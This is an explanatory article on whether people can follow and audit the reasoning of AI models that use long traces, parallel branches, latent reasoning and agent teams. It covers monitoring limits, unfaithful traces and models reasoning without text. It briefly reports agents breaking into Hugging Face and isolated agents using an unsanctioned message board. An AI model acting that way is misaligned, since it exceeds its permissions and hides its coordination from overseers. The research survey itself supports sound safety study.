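# Can humans follow and audit the reasoning of AI models that search many possibilities in parallel?

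## What is the claim, and what is a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, often pages of it, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024. Many current systems also use parallel reasoning, which means they pursue several lines of thought at the same time and then combine the results or choose among them. Developers and safety researchers read the intermediate text to learn what a model is doing and to catch errors or misconduct. Some of them believe this check is failing because the reasoning is becoming too hard for people to follow. Others think the reasoning is familiar in kind and just long. Still others doubt that the text ever recorded the model's reasoning.

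Following a piece of reasoning means understanding how it gets from the question to the answer. Auditing it means checking it for mistakes or wrongdoing.

### Tokens, passes and traces

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters long, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words.

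The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Sebastian Raschka describes in a survey of recent designs, has 22 layers. The numbers inside the network are called activations. The model uses the top layer's output to predict the next token. One pass through the stack is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text to get the next one.

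Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, likens a single pass to a snap answer, the product of broad but shallow thinking. A reasoning model does not have to stop at the snap answer. It writes intermediate thoughts into something like a journal, and later passes take the journal as input. That journal is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Outsiders seldom see one in the raw: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw traces of their models private, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

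### Training that rewards the answer

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human text. They later turn it into a reasoning model by training it further on problems with checkable answers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) explains this stage using DeepSeek R1 as an example. For each problem, the model generates several attempts, each consisting of a trace and then an answer. A separate program checks the answers, and training then adjusts the network so that attempts ending in correct answers become more likely and the rest less likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models learn through such training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

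This is outcome-based training, which in its usual form does not directly reward or penalize the trace. An attempt with a blunder in its trace still earns the full reward if the answer is right.

OpenAI deliberately avoids grading the trace during training. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that if developers reward only outcomes, the model has no direct training incentive to keep bad intentions out of the trace. The company hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect the traces from such grading in the long term.

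Because of the same hands-off policy, nothing in this stage of training keeps the trace readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, attribute the readability of current traces to the earlier stage, in which the network learned to imitate human writing. They expect traces to stay fairly readable while that stage dominates, but warn that much heavier reward training could change this. DeepSeek saw a mild case early on, when R1-Zero, a version trained by reward alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that its accuracy fell when the company retrained it on curated English examples.

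### Why more computation helps

A network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, however hard the question. It can do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel within those steps, but some problems need a long series of results, each built on the one before. Writing a token and feeding it back starts a new pass that can use what the last one produced, so a trace of 1,000 tokens links 1,000 passes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows mathematically that, with T written steps, a network of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can.

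He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the idea on a puzzle that amounts to tracking five cups on a table. Each instruction applies one of 60 rearrangements, and the task is to give the cups' final order. A blind guess is right one time in 60. Small networks that wrote down the current order after every instruction solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the written orders, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Networks that had never learned to write the orders down solved only short lists.

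The effect is also large on ordinary mathematics. When He and colleagues erased the traces of open reasoning models, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition-style problems, AIME and MATH-500. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, since the answer was still in the trace, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything.

These results establish that the trace helps the model solve such problems, but not that a person can read it. The proofs in *Ceiling of a Task* apply equally to a trace in plain English and to one in a private code. On some tasks, the content of the trace hardly matters. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. A theorem by He and colleagues limits what such dots can achieve. They let the network do more arithmetic in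 parallel, but they carry no results forward, so they cannot raise accuracy above what a fixed number of passes could reach.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a model can do between one written token and the next. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that can run without passing through something readable. For a standard network that has L layers, represents each token as a list of D numbers and reads a text of T tokens, this depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so adding layers increases it a lot and lengthening the text increases it very little. For the largest version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations, so any computation that needs a longer chain has to go through the trace.

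A model can also use extra computation to produce many candidate answers, from which a vote or a checking program can select one. This is the simplest kind of parallel reasoning.

### The claim

Pachocki gives the fullest statement of the view that this kind of intelligence lies outside human understanding. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat one simple optimization step an immense number of times, which produces a very complex system that nobody planned. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". He adds that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours, so people cannot assume that it holds to human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would.

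This argument is about where the networks come from, and parallel search plays no special part in it. Pachocki still calls reading the trace an extremely important tool for OpenAI, but says the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

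Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already made the link to search in December 2024, when he said of AI that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes". According to Republic World (2024), he argued that reasoning through millions of options can make any outcome non-obvious. He cited chess programs that the best human players cannot predict, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that baffled experts.

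David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought. In a passage that appears in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they write that more efficient mechanisms "surely exist, using non-human languages", and that a system learning from its own experience could discover them.

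### Two opposing views

Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, thinks the reasoning resembles a human's. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the model had used methods outside its own trace, such as a proof-checking program. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he replied, and he invited people to look at the trace. The version OpenAI had published was a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. If Bubeck is right, a long trace is similar to a mathematician's rough work, but longer and with more dead ends.

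In a forum note on superintelligence, Davidmanheim describes two possibilities. In one, superintelligence is like superhuman chess, which is still chess, so people can watch the program AlphaZero play and see what it is doing, even if they could never have found the moves. In the other, intelligence grows without limit, to levels impossible to understand.

Kambhampati and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by Bubeck and many of the people who worry about monitoring, that the trace records thought. They accept that traces improve accuracy, but object to treating the text as an explanation for the reader. In one experiment, they trained small networks on mazes together with the written steps of a standard search method. Other networks, trained on steps that belonged to different mazes, did as well or better. On this account, the tokens help the network produce a right answer in roughly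 the way that mumbling can jog a person's memory, and any sense a reader finds in them may be accidental. They argue that trust should come from checking the answer itself. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) applies the same objection to safety, and calls it unwise to depend on traces for monitoring in critical settings until better evidence ties them to the network's internal computation.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds a milder version. She told Quanta Magazine that writing a trace does improve results, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and much of it is useless and can be removed.

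### Five ways reasoning can defeat an auditor

People who say that they cannot follow an AI's reasoning may be describing quite different problems.

People may have too much to read. A lawyer who receives two million company emails a week before trial can understand any one of them but can't read them all. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, create the same problem. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), one researcher concluded from an analysis of the incident that agents generate more activity than people can realistically monitor without help from more AI.

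The legibility of a trace is how easily a person can read it as text. A trace may be unreadable, much as a hasty phone note like "blue one, not M's, ask re Tues" makes sense only to its author. Bronson Schoen, who reads raw traces for the safety organization Apollo Research, has found similar language in models during training. Techno 之王 (2026) reports in *人类，越来越难理解AI* that words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" turn up far more often in these traces than in normal English. Schoen estimates that the words carry roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time.

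Latent reasoning takes place in a model's activations and is never put into words, much as a market trader might add up six prices in his head and tell the customer only the total. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*, described a design in which tokens go through some of the layers several times before any text appears. OpenAI had not confirmed the details when Raschka examined the report, and he noted that adding ordinary layers also adds hidden computation.

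A trace can be clear and complete but still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer, just as a pupil can copy a result from a classmate and then write plausible working above it. Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Traces can also mislead readers about whether the answer is correct. In a study by Kambhampati's group, people who saw a trace or a summary of it accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the answer alone.

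Finally, a person may be able to verify every step and still not understand the idea behind them. Someone watching an expert solve a Rubik's cube can confirm that each turn is legal and that the colors line up at the end without knowing why the sequence works. Similarly, when AlphaGo played its 37th move in its match with Lee Sedol, experts could see the move but not its purpose. Davidmanheim is unsure whether the move is impossible to understand in a Go expert's terms or belongs to a new style that people can understand once they rethink the game.

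## How do AI systems explore many possibilities at once?

AI systems explore many possibilities in four main ways. Software can run a model many times on the same question. A single run can split into separate lines of thought and join them again. A network may be able to carry several candidates at once in its activations. A team of agents can divide the work and exchange messages. A branch is one line of thought in any of these searches, and the merge step is the vote, selection or summary that turns the branches into one answer. The methods differ greatly in how much of the search a person could read afterwards.

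### Independent samples

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so running a model twice on the same question gives different traces and sometimes different answers.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

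1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem only 2% of the time (p = 0.02) and makes 100 attempts (k = 100), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. With ten attempts, it is only about 18%.

The formula applies to the success rate on a single problem, so an average over many problems can mislead. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 4% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is also 2%, but a hundred attempts at each problem would solve only about 49% of the set. More sampling helps only with problems that the model occasionally solves.

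The system still has to find the right answer among the hundred answers. For some tasks, a program can do this by running tests on code or checking a formal proof. When no such checker exists, a common substitute is a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency.

Voting works well when wrong attempts reach different answers. If 20% of attempts reach the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 5%, the right answer will usually win. Voting fails when many attempts make the same mistake. Suppose 30% of attempts reach the right answer and 40% reach the same wrong one. With 100 samples, the right answer will almost certainly appear, but the wrong one will probably win, by an expected 40 votes to 30. With 10,000 samples, the expected tally is 4,000 to 3,000, and the wrong answer is even more likely to win.

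In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and also tested another kind of merge step, in which a model reads the attempts and writes a new answer. The table shows some of their results with 16 attempts per problem. BeyondAIME and HMMT are sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test.

| Model and test | Average single attempt | Majority vote | Merged by a model | At least one attempt right |
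|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 70.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, HMMT | 89.8% | 86.7% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 59.4% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 85.3% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

On BeyondAIME, GPT-5 produced the right answer at least once for 91% of the problems, but the vote chose it for only 73%. In two of the four rows, the vote did worse than a single attempt picked at random. Some of the 97% on GPQA-Diamond must come from lucky guesses, since a model that tries a multiple-choice question 16 times will often pick the right option at least once. The merging model usually recovered part of what the vote lost, though not for Claude 4.5 on BeyondAIME.

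If the operator keeps everything, a vote leaves k complete traces, and a person can read each one on its own. The merge step uses only the final answer from each trace, so the vote count is the only reason on record for the winning answer. The difficulty is the amount of text to read. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 64 samples from two small Qwen models took about a million tokens per competition problem. That is about 750,000 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb.

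Operators can save money by not generating all this text. Zheng and Huang's group interrupted every branch at regular intervals and made it give its current answer. On average, the answer that eventually won first took the lead when the branches had reached only 31% of the length of the longest one. Their software therefore stops the whole search once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks. It also cuts off any branch that keeps disagreeing with the leading answer. With the smallest model, this saved 22% of the tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 22.8% to 23.3%. However, the branches that disagree may be the most interesting ones to an auditor, and cutting them off leaves their reasoning incomplete.

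When a model merges the branches, its final answer can rest on reasoning that appears in none of them, so an auditor also needs the merging model's own trace. *HEAVYSKILL*, for example, instructs the model to assess each attempt critically instead of following the majority, and to work out the answer again if every attempt looks wrong. Before merging, the software shortens the traces, because sixteen full ones can exceed the amount of text that a model can take in, and shuffles them to keep the model from favoring a particular position in the list. The instructions also require the final response to contain only the answer, so users do not see the model's comparison of the attempts.

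### Branches inside one run

Independent samples all start from the beginning, so they repeat a lot of work. A single run can avoid this by splitting partway through. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this with two operations, spawn and join.

The model starts by writing an ordinary reasoning trace. When it reaches work it can divide, it writes a marker that opens a parallel block, followed by a numbered outline of the parts. The surrounding software then starts a thread for each part by sending the model a separate request for each one, all at once. Each request contains the question, the trace so far, the outline and the number of the thread to write. The model writes each thread without access to the text of the others. When all the threads are finished, the software pastes their text into the trace in order, and the model continues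 with access to all of it.

Lian and colleagues trained a model to answer faster by rewarding right answers and adding a small bonus for shortening the longest chain of tokens. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 72.2% for a similar model that wrote everything in sequence. The longest chain fell from an average of 15,100 tokens to 13,200. The reduction in waiting time ranged from almost nothing on one set to about a third on another, where many problems contained separate calculations.

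This merge step discards nothing. The finished text reads from top to bottom like any other trace, and the same model can also write it in sequence, without the extra software. A person who can follow an ordinary trace can follow this one, and the markers help by labeling the purpose of each part.

*Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a summary to the structure. When the model reaches a difficult step, it writes a marker and the software opens several path blocks. The model tries the step separately in each block, then writes a summary block that combines the findings and settles any conflicts. The paths stay in the context along with the summary, so later reasoning can draw on both. An auditor needs the full text to compare the paths with the summary and see what was left out.

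Reasoning paths that are written separately can still influence each other inside the network. One version of Parallel-R1 left the network's design unchanged, so information from one path could leak into another through the activations. A second version prevented this by restricting each path to its own text and the text that all paths share. The first version scored slightly higher, averaging 48.9% on four mathematics tests against 47.1% for the better of two variants of the second. Ordinary reward training gave 45.1%. An auditor can treat agreement between isolated paths as some support for each, but agreement is weaker evidence when the paths can influence each other.

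Early in training, the model opened parallel paths near the start of a solution to look for an approach. Later, it tended to find an answer in a single line of reasoning and open the paths near the end to check it. Zheng and Zhang's group think this was a cautious response to the reward, since early exploration can introduce mistakes once the model has become good at the problems. When they rewarded the parallel format directly in another experiment, the share of answers that used it rose to 80%, but accuracy on one test fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. A parallel block in a trace may therefore appear because training rewarded the format, even if the problem did not call for a search.

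#### Subtasks and trials

Branches can serve two purposes, which *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls subtasks and trials. Subtasks are parts of a job that all need doing. For example, a geometry problem may require two distances, and the solution fails if either is missing. Trials are competing attempts at the same thing, and one may be enough.

One example is a puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, using each number once. DeepSeek-R1 tried 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which gives 21; 9 × (10 − 6) − 9, which gives 27; and (9 + 9) × (10 − 6), which gives 72. It eventually found 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9, which gives 24. None of these attempts depends on the others, so a computer could run them all at the same time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them one after another because ordinary reasoning traces are sequential.

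Zhang and colleagues counted how often each kind occurs in the traces of nine models. They used 100 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics collection, and 100 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many academic subjects. On the exam, trials made up more than half of the steps that could run in parallel for every model, including 65.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 70.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76.1% for GPT-5.5. Every model had a lower share of trials on the mathematics problems, where two Gemini models had more subtasks than trials.

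These figures are rough because a language model sorted the steps, and the commercial models' traces are hidden, so the researchers could only count steps in published summaries, which may well omit failed attempts or group them together. Still, the pattern is the same in the five open models, whose full traces were available. Much of these models' reasoning on hard problems consists of trying things that might not work, even when they write everything in a single sequence. Running these attempts in parallel changes their timing more than their content.

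Parason, the system that the researchers built next, adds the text of every trial to the trace, even if only one succeeds, and the model continues from all of them. An auditor can therefore see what the model rejected, but this does not reduce the amount of reading. On the hardest problems in one competition, the system generated an average of 50,300 tokens, while the longest chain was 29,000. The computer has to wait only for the longest chain, but a person checking the whole search has to read the total, which is about 38,000 words for a single problem.

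Companies seldom disclose which method their commercial products use. Zheng and Zhang's group report that Google partly credited parallel thinking for Gemini's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lian and colleagues note that the mechanism in Google's Deep Think mode may differ from standard sampling and voting. Outsiders can't tell whether an answer won a vote or came from branches within one run.

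### Parallel work inside the activations

Sampling and branching both produce text. Latent reasoning might allow a search that never appears as text, because a list of numbers, unlike a written token, can represent a mixture of possibilities.

A map might have one-way roads from A to B and C, from B to a dead end at D, from C to E, and from E to X. A model that writes out its search for a route from A to X might try B and D, then go back and try C, E and X. A network can also represent each place as a list of numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for B and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for C, with the other three positions for D, E and X. The list (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0, 0) then represents B and C together, a mixture that researchers call a superposition. If the network feeds this list back into itself instead of choosing a token, it can follow every road from B and C in the next pass, adding D and E at the same time.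 One more pass adds X.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a network with only two layers can search any such map using at most as many latent steps as there are roads in the longest route between two places. When a network of fixed depth reasons in writing, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places. On a map with 100 places and a longest route of ten roads, that means at most ten latent steps, compared with on the order of 10,000 written ones. A shorter written method may exist.

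*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) gives a more general result. It treats a calculation as a graph in which each point is one operation, and lines connect it to the operations whose results it uses. The graph's size is its number of points, and its depth is the length of the longest chain from input to output.

Adding eight numbers is a small example. Four additions combine the numbers in pairs, two more combine the four results, and a last one gives the total. These seven additions form a graph three levels deep. A written trace can do them one at a time, in seven steps, while a latent network that runs its layers in a loop can do a whole level on each loop and finish in three loops. With 1,024 numbers, the trace needs 1,023 steps and the network needs ten loops.

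Xu and Sato prove that a number of written steps proportional to the size of the graph is enough, as is a number of latent loops proportional to its depth. However, the latent method needs a network that grows with the graph, so that it can do all the computations on one level at once. They also prove that, for some classes of problem, written reasoning cannot match latent reasoning in the same small number of steps. That proof depends on widely held but unproven assumptions about computational complexity.

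In one set of experiments, small looped networks needed far fewer loops than written reasoning needed steps. When the task was to decide whether one point in a graph of 32 points could be reached from another, six loops gave 99% accuracy. Written reasoning got 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for 64 written steps.

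Written reasoning has its own advantage because the model chooses tokens randomly. It can try random cases and use them to estimate a total, as a pollster does. Latent loops always produce the same result from the same input. Xu and Sato prove, again under an assumption about complexity, that written reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning cannot. When they asked networks for random valid colorings of a graph, the looped networks repeatedly produced solutions from a smaller set.

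These results establish what a network could do. Whether trained models really search this way is a separate matter, and the evidence is mixed.

The best evidence in favor comes from small networks trained for the purpose. Zhu and Hao's group found that a two-layer network that reasoned in latent steps beat a 12-layer network that wrote its steps out on the map problem. The smaller network's internal lists appeared to hold several possible routes, even though its training examples included only the best one. In a second paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), the group offered an explanation. During training, the network comes to follow any one road more strongly, but only up to a limit. Because of that limit, a network that is unsure which route is correct gives several of them similar weight.

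Large models that first learned from ordinary text behave differently. Soft thinking is one way to give such a model a mixture without extra training. Instead of choosing one token, the software averages the lists of numbers that represent all the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back into the model. Supporters have suggested that this lets the model follow many lines of reasoning at once in a kind of hidden search tree. However, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that the basic version generally does worse than ordinary written tokens on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

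In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined the activations of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, while it used soft thinking. At intervals, they replaced the weighted average of tokens with the single most likely token and compared the activations that followed. These were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.996 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The averages were barely mixtures, because one token usually had nearly all the weight. When tokens did mix, they tended to be alternatives such as two kinds of bracket, rather than different ideas about how to solve a problem.

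Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Coconut, which trains a model to take latent steps by feeding its top layer's output straight back in, on a logic puzzle much like the map problem. A version of GPT-2 that had first learned from ordinary text scored 99% both with and without the latent steps. Its internal numbers already favored the final answer at the first step, so it seems to have found a shortcut and then carried the answer along. But when a two-layer network learned the puzzle from scratch, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without the latent steps, and its intermediate lists contained both the correct next place and some wrong neighbors. They suspect that training on ordinary text causes the difference, because it teaches a network to commit to one token at a time.

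In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison network with fixed filler tokens instead of latent steps, so it fed nothing back. Its activations showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut's, with more and more weight on places that lead to the goal. The pattern alone therefore cannot show that a latent search is taking place.

Latent steps can be essential to a model's accuracy without searching in parallel. When Aswal and colleagues removed them from Coconut, accuracy on the logic puzzle hardly changed, but accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Even on the arithmetic problems, the activations rarely seemed to hold several candidate results at once.

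Small networks can learn to search in superposition when researchers train them from scratch on a suitable puzzle, but there is no good evidence yet that large language models do it. The experiments that failed to find it did not test networks that repeat some of their layers, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does.

If a large model did search this way, it would leave little record that people could read. An operator could save the activations, but nobody can read lists of numbers as they would read a written trace. There would also be no separate merge step to inspect, because the network would narrow down the candidates internally before it wrote a token. Rejected candidates would leave nothing in the text. The user would see an answer, perhaps with an explanation written only after the model had chosen it.

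### Teams of agents

An agent repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a program, and reads the result. In a team, one agent usually acts as an orchestrator, which divides the task, starts other agents and combines their reports. Wang and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern in tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

They also turned their method into a page of plain instructions that Claude Code can load. The orchestrator first judges whether a task is hard enough to justify using several subagents. If it is, the orchestrator starts them, suggests that they use different strategies, and compares their results. The user may see only the final answer and not know that a dozen agents worked on it.

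Those subagents work alone, so the result is much like independent sampling. Other systems let the branches communicate while they work. PaCoRe, described by Zhang and colleagues, runs several rounds of parallel exploration and passes messages between rounds. Teams can be very large. According to Live Science, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in its 2026 search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Agents can also communicate in ways that nobody planned. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had used an unsanctioned message board before and during the Hugging Face break-in.

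Communication between agents affects how strongly their agreement supports a result. The formula for repeated sampling assumes that attempts are independent, but if one agent reports a false result and twenty others build on it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the first report. Messages can also save a lot of work, since an agent that receives a report of a dead end does not have to explore it.

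The full record of a team of agents consists of every agent's trace, the messages and the actions. The messages are often the easiest part to read, but they leave out most of the reasoning. An agent may report that an approach failed without explaining why, and an auditor then has to search that agent's trace for the reason. The reasons for a decision may also be in another agent's trace, so no trace is complete by itself. The orchestrator leaves most of this record out of its report, and the user normally sees only the finished work and perhaps a short account of how the team did it.

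A single agent usually does no reasoning while it waits for a program to finish. *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that time to run four side branches of reasoning. One looks for unproven assumptions in the latest plan, one recalls earlier instructions that still apply, one prepares for likely results, and one thinks of alternatives. In an example about fixing a bug, the side branches produce a reminder that old code must keep working, and the agent avoids a change that it would have had to undo.

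Each branch writes separate notes of up to 25 words each. When the program's result arrives, the software stops all four branches, deletes any unfinished note and keeps up to five notes from each branch. Sun and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks. The agents needed fewer turns on average in all nine combinations of model and task set. Success rates rose significantly in two of them, by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points, and did not change significantly in the other seven.

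The surviving notes are short and clear, but there can be a lot of them. On one set of programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about 53 turns per task, enough for more than 1,000 notes. The software puts the notes in an unexpected place, at the end of the message that contains the program's result. An auditor who reads only the agent's main reasoning will therefore miss them, and one who reads the program's results will find the model's own thoughts mixed in.

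## Do reasoning models search the way people do?

People who call a machine's reasoning non-human can mean three things. Some mean its speed or quantity. A program that opens a lock by trying all 10,000 four-digit codes does what a patient thief would do, only faster. Others mean that its strategy is unusual. A person could name all the options but would not choose among them as the machine does. Still others mean that the reasoning depends on concepts people do not have, so someone could read every line slowly and still not understand it.

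The auditor's problem depends on how the model's reasoning differs from a person's. If the model produces a large amount of ordinary reasoning, the audit needs more readers or better tools. If its strategy is unusual, a reader can follow each sentence but misjudge which ones mattered. If its concepts are unusual, the reader has to learn them before checking anything.

Nobody disputes the quantity. Strategy is harder to judge, and most of the direct comparisons between models and people bear on it.

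### Problems that take people longer

In November 2025, a group at MIT led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in the journal PNAS. The group gave people and reasoning models the same problems and compared how much effort the problems took each of them. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

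There were seven types of problem. Two were arithmetic, written in digits or in words. The others were syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, puzzles about relations (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), questions about everyday causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reused every type except ARC. It lists 60 participants for the arithmetic, 24 for the syllogisms, 84 for the consistency problems, 310 for the relations and 58 for the causes.

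The longer people took over a problem, the more tokens the models tended to write. Among problems of the same type, the correlation between human time and the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match, so trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times. Across types, the correlation between the averages was 0.97. Both people and models spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on ARC. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only a handful of task types, which differ enormously in difficulty.

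Neither number is enough to identify the method. One person may sort a hand of cards by slotting each new card into place, and another by repeatedly picking out the lowest card left. Both take longer with more cards, so their times will correlate closely. Dujmović, one of the study's critics, makes a similar point by comparing a bird with a car. Identifying the method requires other evidence, such as the arithmetic circuits researchers have traced inside some models. The study's first author, Andrea de Varda, accepts this limit and, with colleagues, defends the match as a similarity in effort rather than in algorithm.

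Other critics doubted that the token counts measured effort at all. Vankov and colleagues pointed to long traces for questions as easy as 2 + 2. They also found that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made almost no difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks. They concluded that the model might simply have learned to write at length.

Hu and Wang tested this with two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times barely changed, but that is weak evidence because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces either. Their comparison of similar arithmetic problems is more informative. It covered addition and subtraction, problems with and without a carry, two numbers and three, and one-digit and two-digit numbers. The harder version had the longer trace in 47 of 48 cases. People also took longer over a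 carry when the problem was written in digits, but not reliably when it was written in words. The larger model's traces showed much the same pattern, which a general habit of writing too much would not produce.

The match seems to come from reward training. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the traces of a reward-trained model. The smaller models kept the long, deliberate style, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. A trace can therefore look like careful human work even when the model's effort matches human effort much less closely.

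Hard arithmetic often looks hard, so a model could learn to write more whenever it sees long numbers. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used 160 problems without such cues. In one of them, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver decides which explanation fits better: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance. (It was the phone.)

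Arthur timed 120 people and adjusted for the length of the text. The correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur asked to think step by step, reached 0.20, but the gap was too small to rule out chance. People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People got 82.5% right where DeepSeek-R1 was correct and 47.8% where it was wrong, which is about what guessing would give.

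Arthur found that averaging the trace lengths from 25 randomly varied runs of GPT-OSS-20B raised their correlation with human times from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur suggests that random sampling lets a model explore several paths. But averaging also removes noise, which alone would raise a correlation.

These timing experiments suggest that at least some of the same things are probably difficult for both models and people. A model could still reach its answers by a strategy that no person would use.

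### Looking ahead in a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines strategy directly, using a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Psychologists had already studied how people plan in this game. It is also much less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to play from memory.

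The researchers held a tournament among 27 models, counting different effort settings as separate models. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. For 13 of the models, the companies release only summaries of their reasoning traces, so the analysis covers the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. These produced 9,696 traces.

A search tree is a diagram of the moves a player considers. The current board is at the root, the player's possible moves branch off it, the opponent's replies branch off those, and so on. GPT-5 extracted the trees by reading each trace and listing every move the model had explicitly considered. It was told not to infer any others. The researchers then drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-drawn one in 75% of cases, and most of the rest differed only slightly. The greatest depth, which is the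 number of moves in the longest line of play, matched in 98.6% of cases.

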